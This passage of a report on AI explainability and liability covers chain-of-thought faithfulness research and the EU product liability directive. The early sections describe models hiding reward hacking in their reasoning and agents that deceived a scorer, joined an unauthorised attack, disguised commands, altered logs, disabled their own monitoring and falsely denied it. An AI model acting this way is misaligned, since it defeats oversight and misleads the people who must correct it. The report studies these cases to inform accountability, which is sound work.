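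### Whether a model can explain itself

When someone asks an agent why it did something, its language model generates a fluent answer in the same way as any other text. That answer is not guaranteed to describe the computation that led to the action.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI developer, gives a simple example of this. It traces how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they produced the correct answer, 95. When the model was asked how it got there, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which it had not used.

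*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by another Anthropic team, tested how far a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem, can be trusted. Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the model's chain of thought mentioned it.

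Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Some hints were presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, much like the help OpenAI's agents were looking for. Claude acknowledged these 41 per cent of the time and R1 only 19 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

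The team also trained models on questions where picking a marked wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to pick it on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in most versions of the experiment their written reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time. An investigator who read that reasoning would have found a plausible argument for each answer and almost no trace of cheating.

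The Hugging Face transcripts were more revealing. OpenAI found that the agents wrote very openly about their attempts to deceive the scorer, and METR found agents that recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. The kind of task probably explains the difference. A model can follow a hint without writing about it, but coordinating a break-in over several days is much harder without writing down the plan. An admission in a chain of thought is therefore useful evidence of misconduct, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

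Even then, an agent's written thought that an action was "unauthorized" is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about it, because the monitors that would have reported it to staff were off.

Investigators also have to know that a transcript is genuine. The agents tried to alter records of their own actions. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained commands that an agent had successfully disguised, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its scorers and monitors read. Both can be true if OpenAI keeps a separate record that agents can't change, and a court would need that record.

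In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two other cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent falsely denied having done so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought the agents might simply have been too persistent but had no satisfying explanation. The company lacked one even though it had the models, the logs and some of the world's leading experts on them, so a law requiring it to explain the two actions could have produced only a guess or an admission of ignorance. OpenAI's November system card reported that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

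Researchers are also trying to read a model's internal activity instead of relying on its own account. Some of their tools take the numbers inside a model as it works and describe them in words. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult for Anthropic's team, but that translating this activity into words is turning out to be practical. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

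Such a translation could contradict an agent's false denial and give investigators a lead. In court, it would be another post-hoc explanation, produced by a separate tool that can also make mistakes. The other side's expert could fairly ask how often the tool had been right in cases where researchers already knew the answer.

### Rerunning an agent to find the cause

Investigators can also test for causes directly by rerunning an agent's work with one step changed. Mahale's simulation of a chain in which only the second and fourth steps affect the outcome shows how easily such tests can go wrong.

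Each of the first three steps comes out as 0 or 1 with equal probability. The fourth copies the second nine times out of ten and otherwise does the opposite. The outcome is the average of the two steps that matter:

outcome = ½ × step 2 + ½ × step 4

In the run under investigation, both steps came out as 1, so the outcome was 1. An investigator repeats one step many times and measures how much the average outcome changes.

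Suppose the later steps make fresh random choices each time. Repeating the first step then makes the second step choose again, and it comes out as 1 only half the time. The average outcome drops to 0.50, so the useless first step scores 0.50 − 1 = −0.50. Repeating the decisive second step has the same effect, so it also scores −0.50.

The test finds the right step if the later steps reuse their original random choices. Repeating the first step then changes nothing, so it scores 0. Repeating the second step gives 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The fourth step copies that result in both cases, so the average outcome is 0.50 and the second step again scores −0.50.

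It fails when the fourth step does the opposite of the second, which happens in about one run in ten. In such a run, the second step was 1 and the fourth was 0, so the outcome was ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.50. Changing the second step to 0 changes the fourth to 1, which leaves the outcome at 0.50. The second step therefore scores 0, the same as the two steps that do nothing, even though it is the decisive one.

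| Step | Fresh randomness | Original randomness | Original randomness, one run in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: retrieves the item | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 3: no influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4: acts on the item | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.45 |

If one company had supplied the retrieval step and another the final step, the first could cite its score of 0 in the last column to deny any part in the outcome. An investigator could expose the mistake with an additional test that holds the final step at what it did in the real run and repeats only the retrieval step, which then scores −0.25. The effects cancel exactly only because the two steps count equally towards the outcome, but an investigator looking at a real agent wouldn't know the weights in advance.

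These tests need a log that records what each step received, what it did and the random numbers behind its choice. Mahale also wants the random numbers tied to particular steps, because a changed run may carry out its steps in a different order. Ordinary event logs contain much less, and the logging duties that the EU has postponed to December 2027 do not clearly require this much.

The log would also have to identify the exact software and hardware. Mahale cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times, with its random choices switched off, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the server processed requests in batches of different sizes, which slightly changed the arithmetic. With software that avoided this problem, all 1,000 answers were identical.

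Nobody has tested Mahale's method on a deployed system. Applying it to the Hugging Face breach would be far harder than analysing four steps, because hundreds of agents were reading one another's messages and acting on another company's servers, which have since changed. OpenAI's comparison of models with and without its usual safeguards didn't require reconstructing the breach, because it measured how often models misbehaved in new runs. The comparison can't show which agent or message was decisive in July, but a negligence claim against OpenAI would not require that information.

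## Europe's product liability rules and compensation without an explanation

OpenAI could not explain why its agents had weakened their own monitoring. When a product injures someone and its maker similarly cannot explain why, the law can either deny the injured person compensation or make the maker pay without an explanation. From 9 December 2026, the EU's product liability rules will often require the maker to pay.

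The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It imposes liability without fault, but an injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and causation. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service on or after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 law continues to cover older ones.

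### Who pays and for what

The manufacturer is liable for a defective product. Software, including AI systems, now clearly counts as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or over the internet. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is not its manufacturer but could become one by substantially modifying it. Volunteers who publish free open-source software outside any business are exempt, but the exemption does not cover a company that builds their code into something it sells.

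If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if neither exists, the company that stored and dispatched the product. A shop becomes liable if it can't name any of these firms, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request.

These rules deal with much of the "many hands" problem. When several firms are liable for the same injury, the injured person can demand the full sum from any of them, and the firms must divide it among themselves. A third party's carelessness doesn't reduce what she receives. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed only its own share, about $43 million of roughly $129 million in losses. With the same findings and losses, a manufacturer under the EU's rules would owe the victims the whole $129 million, and could then try to recover part of it from the driver if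 national law allowed.

The directive compensates only individuals. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. In *Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products*, the European consumer organisation BEUC welcomes the removal of an old €500 minimum. National laws can't cap the compensation.

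### A claim without an explanation

Suppose Daiva, who lives in Vilnius, buys a motorised walking frame in 2027. Its cameras feed a neural network, which adds power when it detects a slope. One day the frame shoots forward on a level path. Daiva falls, breaks her hip and smashes her €300 glasses. The manufacturer, in Seoul, examines the frame and can't say why the network switched on the motor.

| Step | What Daiva must prove | What the court may presume | What an explanation would change |
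|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to sue | Who made or imported the frame | Nothing | Nothing |
| Damage | Her injury and losses | Nothing | Nothing |
| Defect | The frame was less safe than the public is entitled to expect | A defect, on any of four grounds described below | It could prove the defect directly or help the maker deny it |
| Causation | The defect made her fall | The link, if such injuries are typical of the defect, or if proof is too difficult and the link is likely | It could confirm the link or point to another cause |
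| Defences | Nothing, because the maker must prove them | Nothing | It could show whether anyone could have found the defect earlier |

Daiva can sue the importer in Warsaw, and her hospital records and bills prove the damage. To prove the defect, she will probably need evidence that only the maker has.

Article 9 lets her ask the court to order disclosure once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. A neighbour's account of the fall and a hospital report might be enough. She could ask for the motor's log, the maker's test results and other users' complaints. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them. It might therefore refuse her the source code, as most American courts did in the TrueAllele cases.

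The court can also order the maker to present complicated evidence in a form Daiva can understand. Under the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, disclosure can include new documents compiled from evidence the maker already has. That could give Daiva a readable timeline of the accident, but the maker probably does not have to carry out a new analysis of why the network acted as it did.

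If the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the frame was defective. It also presumes this if the frame didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of injury. Such a requirement might be to keep a log, in which case the maker can't benefit from having recorded nothing. But this protection exists only where the law requires a log, and the EU has postponed some of the AI Act's logging duties.

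The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes. A walking frame that drives itself forward on level ground may qualify too, though the maker would object if the frame's log showed a hard push on the handles.

Suppose the log does show a hard push, but two other users have reported that their frames registered pushes they never made. Daiva's expert can't tell from the network whether this happened to her. Article 10 helps claimants who face excessive difficulties because of technical or scientific complexity. If this applies to Daiva, she has to show only that a defect was likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or how its workings make her case harder to prove.

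National courts often require a high degree of probability. If the judge thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the frame was defective, Daiva might lose under the usual standard but win under this rule. The directive doesn't define "likely", so courts in different countries may disagree about borderline cases.

Causation is easier to establish, because a fall is a typical result of a walking frame suddenly accelerating. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with medical evidence that Daiva fainted before the frame moved.

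Suppose an expert discovers that the network mistook a shadow for a slope. Daiva no longer needs a presumption of defect, but she receives the same compensation. The explanation is more useful to the maker, which can fix its other frames and perhaps recover money from the firm that supplied the vision software. The two companies, not Daiva's lawyer, have to find out why the network acted as it did if they want to divide the cost of the compensation, and they can better afford the experts.

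The directive therefore gives makers a reason to build systems they can explain, without requiring them to. A maker can rebut a presumption by giving a convincing account of a harmless cause. Without such an account, it has to rely on its logs and tests. The directive also gives makers a reason to produce convincing but wrong accounts, so courts would need to check post-hoc explanations as carefully as in any other setting.

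### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A maker can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. What the maker itself knew is irrelevant. If Daiva's opponent can't explain the frame's behaviour even after the accident, it might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect beforehand.

But an engineer can discover a defect by finding that the frame sometimes lurches, without knowing why it does. If a few thousand hours of walking on sunny paths would have revealed the fault, the defence should fail. The relevant period lasts as long as the maker controls the product, which includes being able to update its software. Complaints that arrived after Daiva bought her frame but before she fell could therefore also defeat the defence.

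The argument is stronger if the frame lurches so rarely that no realistic test would have caught it. The recitals count against it, since they state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This answers Matthias, who thought nobody could be responsible for a lift that had changed its own parameters. However, the passage concerns whether a product is defective and does not abolish the defence, so courts will have to decide how the two interact. Member states can also remove the defence, either by keeping existing laws that exclude it or by excluding it for specific kinds of product if the public interest justifies this.

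Makers can also normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They can't use this argument for software they still control. The court may reduce Daiva's compensation if she carelessly ignored a safety update. She must sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the firm responsible. Her right to compensation normally expires ten years after the frame went on sale.

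### Harms outside the directive

Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves create liability under the directive, so most of the people in the earlier cases would get nothing from it. Ruth lost a hotel contract, CK could not get a cheap phone contract, and Derek Mobley says software kept him from getting jobs. The investor who sold her shares at the bottom of the Flash Crash lost only money. Hugging Face could not claim either, because it is a company. They keep any rights they have under other laws, but without the directive's presumptions.

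As a result, Europe's rights to explanations and its new compensation rules mostly help different people. Someone refused credit or a job may be entitled to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act or the GDPR, but the new rules don't make it easier for her to get compensation. They do make it easier for Daiva, who may never get an explanation.

Medical software is closer to the boundary of what the directive covers. A patient whose cancer an AI system misses has suffered a physical injury, but the directive does not treat information as a product. The maker of a medical chatbot might argue that its answers are information, like the text of a medical book. The patient seems to have the better argument, because she is complaining about the software that produced the answer, and the directive expressly covers AI systems. She would still have to show that the tool was less safe than people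 are entitled to expect, and the existence of a more accurate tool would not be enough to prove that.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had proposed a second law for people who could not use product liability. Its reasoning from September 2022, quoted in the law firm Wiggin's note *EU AI Liability Directive*, was that national laws generally require victims to prove that someone did something wrong, and that the complexity, autonomy and opacity of AI can make this very difficult.

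The proposal would have kept those national laws but made fault easier to prove. *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*, by the law firm Covington, compares the proposal with a more radical idea from a study that the Parliament published in July 2025. The study found both the product directive and the withdrawn proposal inadequate for high-risk AI, and recommended strict liability.

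| Law or proposal | Must the claimant show fault? | Must she show a defect? | How it helps her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability directive | No | Yes | Disclosure, and presumptions of defect and causation |
| Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | Yes | No | Disclosure, and presumptions of fault and causation |
| Strict liability for high-risk AI | No | No | She needs to show only that the system caused her harm |

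The withdrawn proposal might have helped Ruth if her bakery had been in the EU. If the bank or the credit agency had refused to disclose how it checked her file, a court might have presumed that it had been careless. But the proposal would have made existing claims easier to prove without creating a new claim for financial loss, so she could have won money only where national law already compensated people for lost business.

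In May 2025 the Parliament's internal market committee rejected the proposed AI liability directive by 32 votes to 15 and called it premature, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. Euronews (2025) reported that technology companies thought the revised product liability rules were enough, while consumer groups welcomed the planned law. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. Two months later the Parliament's legal affairs committee voted against challenging the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

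### The split over reviving it

The breach at Hugging Face and other incidents reopened the argument. On 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed openly in the Parliament about whether to bring the rules back.

Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger, whom everyone expects to pay. She wants a liability law that also covers the development and testing of AI.

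The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. She also argued that Europe must lead in developing AI to shape the world's rules, and that its developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the proposal, but that national governments were very reluctant and an agreement was unlikely soon. He said the AI Act and the product directive already cover some aspects of liability.

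Kokalari's argument about the AI Act doesn't address the main complaint. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the act, notes that its fines can punish a company without compensating the company's victims. Kokalari's concern about cost is more serious, especially for small firms, but no one in the debate gave an estimate of what the withdrawn rules would have cost them.

From December, an AI product that burns down somebody's house will fall under the same directive as a charger that does, so Van Sparrentak's charger is not a good example of the gap. Her point about testing is better, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested and the directive would have given the company no claim. The withdrawn proposal might not have helped either, since Hugging Face would still have needed a court with jurisdiction and a national law covering its loss.

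Several member states may miss the 9 December 2026 deadline for writing the directive into national law. *EU Product Liability Directive*, a survey from the summer by the law firm Reed Smith, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Another 12 states, including Germany and Italy, had prepared drafts. The *PLD implementation tracker* describes the disclosure duties and presumptions as particularly challenging for German law.

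Delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, someone like Daiva might have to rely on the old national law. Judges would interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they could.

### Whether a fair trial needs an explanation

The directive lets a court rule on an event that nobody in the courtroom understands. Grozdanovski objected to this in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* in 2024, when the directive and the AI Liability Directive were still proposals.

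Grozdanovski argues that the EU's rules on evidence mainly help courts check whether a company followed the required standards, while litigants want to know how the AI system works and why anyone should trust its output. He bases this partly on American disputes such as *Pickett* and *Loomis*. He compares the EU's approach to what Spinoza called the refuge of ignorance. In Spinoza's example, a stone falls from a roof and kills a passer-by, and some people keep asking for the cause of each cause until the only answer left is the will of God.

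He concludes that courts also need post-hoc explanations of the harmful output. Without them, the parties can't argue on equal terms or properly contest each other's evidence, as the right to a fair trial requires.

This argument works well for Pickett and Loomis, who faced prison because of a program's calculations, but less well for Daiva. She can contest the maker's evidence about the push on the handles without knowing what the network computed. If she needed a faithful explanation to win and none existed, a rule meant to make her trial fairer would leave her without compensation.

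Grozdanovski also worries about defendants, and this objection is stronger. A company that can't explain its product may be unable to rebut a presumption even when the product was safe. But it can still use logs, tests and medical evidence, and it chose to sell a device it couldn't explain. Presumptions would be harder to justify against an importer that had no say in the design, although the importer may be able to recover what it pays from the manufacturer.

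### Lower liability for explainable systems

A different proposal would reduce developers' liability as they demonstrated more explainability. *Legal Liability for Unavoidable AI Harm Should Depend on Explainability* (2025), a conference presentation listed by Lingnan University in Hong Kong, uses game theory to study harms that developers can't completely prevent, such as a language model's fabrications. Courts would use industry benchmarks to help judge whether a harm was unavoidable or came from poor design.

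Suppose a company's products will cause €2 million of harm. Explanation tools would cost €500,000, prevent €300,000 of that harm and give the company a 40 per cent discount on its liability.

| | No tools, full liability | Tools, full liability | Tools, 40% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | €2,000,000 | €1,700,000 | €1,700,000 |
| Company's compensation payments | €2,000,000 | €1,700,000 | €1,020,000 |
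| Company's total cost | €2,000,000 | €2,200,000 | €1,520,000 |
| Harm left uncompensated | €0 | €0 | €680,000 |

The company buys the tools only with the discount, because under full liability they cost more than they save. But the discount leaves injured people with €680,000 of uncompensated harm. If the tools have other benefits, such as helping rival companies avoid the same fault, a subsidy could pay for the tools without reducing anyone's compensation.

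The liability discount would also require a reliable measure of explainability. Slack and colleagues built a discriminatory model that could fool two standard explanation methods, and companies would have more reason to try this if a good explainability score reduced their liability. The product directive leaves little room for such a discount, because national law can't limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. Lawmakers could more easily discount regulatory fines, since that wouldn't reduce victims' compensation.

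### Strict liability, deterrence and insurance

Advocates of strict liability think whoever is best able to prevent harm, usually the developer, should pay for it. The July 2025 study for the Parliament proposes strict liability for high-risk AI. Covington explains that a claimant would have to show only that the system caused the harm. Daiva would no longer need to argue about what the public may expect of a walking frame, though the maker could still claim that she had fainted.

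The argument from deterrence is strongest where fault is hard to prove. Suppose a better sensor costs the frame's maker €200,000 and prevents €300,000 of injuries. A maker that pays for every injury saves €100,000 by fitting it. If only one victim in five could prove fault, the sensor would reduce the maker's compensation bill by just €60,000, so the maker would save money by leaving it out. An explainability requirement could also strengthen the incentive to fit the sensor by helping more victims prove fault, but only if the explanations were accurate and victims could use them. Strict liability gives the maker the same incentive without either condition.

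When professionals use the system, it is harder to say who can best prevent harm. The hospital, not the developer, decides whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's answer. If only the developer pays compensation, the hospital has less reason to take care.

Strict liability can discourage the use of a safer tool if the older method stays under fault-based rules. In the earlier example, an AI tool cut the number of patients wrongly sent home from 20 to 12 in every 1,000. If compensation were £100,000 per patient, doctors working alone would owe £1 million, because only ten of their 20 mistakes were careless. A strictly liable developer would owe £1.2 million for all 12. The old method looks cheaper only because ten of the patients it harmed get nothing. A scheme that compensated every patient under either method would remove this disincentive.

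Insurance can spread these costs, and insurers can often set a price from how often the frames injure people and how much each injury costs, without knowing why the frames fail. If 10,000 frames are in use, one in 2,000 injures someone each year, and each injury costs €20,000, the expected cost is €100,000 a year, or €10 a frame.

But new AI products have no such history, and one update can change every frame at once. If a bad update caused one frame in 20 to injure its owner in the same week, the bill would be €10 million. An insurer might refuse to cover that risk, or might first demand tests and an account of how the system works. Insurance also weakens deterrence unless safer makers pay lower premiums.

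The directive doesn't require makers to buy insurance. If a liable firm goes bankrupt, the injured person may have to depend on a compensation scheme, and member states can choose whether to create one. The Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance by 9 December 2030.

### Payment without an answer

Besides the €20,000, Daiva may want the maker to tell her what happened, admit that it sold a dangerous frame and stop selling it. A right to compensation doesn't entitle her to any of this. The maker's insurer could pay her after one letter, and the company could treat such payments as a normal business cost. Benifei complains that the AI Act allows companies to be punished without paying their victims, but strict liability lets them pay victims without having to explain their conduct to anyone.

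The objection is a good reason not to rely on compensation alone, but it doesn't justify making Daiva wait for an explanation before she is paid. A trial can still provide some accountability, because the maker has to answer questions in court and a judge has to decide whether the frame was safe enough. Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. If a court has found one frame defective, later courts can treat others from the same production series as defective too.

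A settlement would leave no judgment to publish. The people still using the frames need someone to find out about the shadow and the slope, whether or not Daiva has been paid. A safety regulator could require the maker to investigate, and could order a recall if the maker had no good answer.
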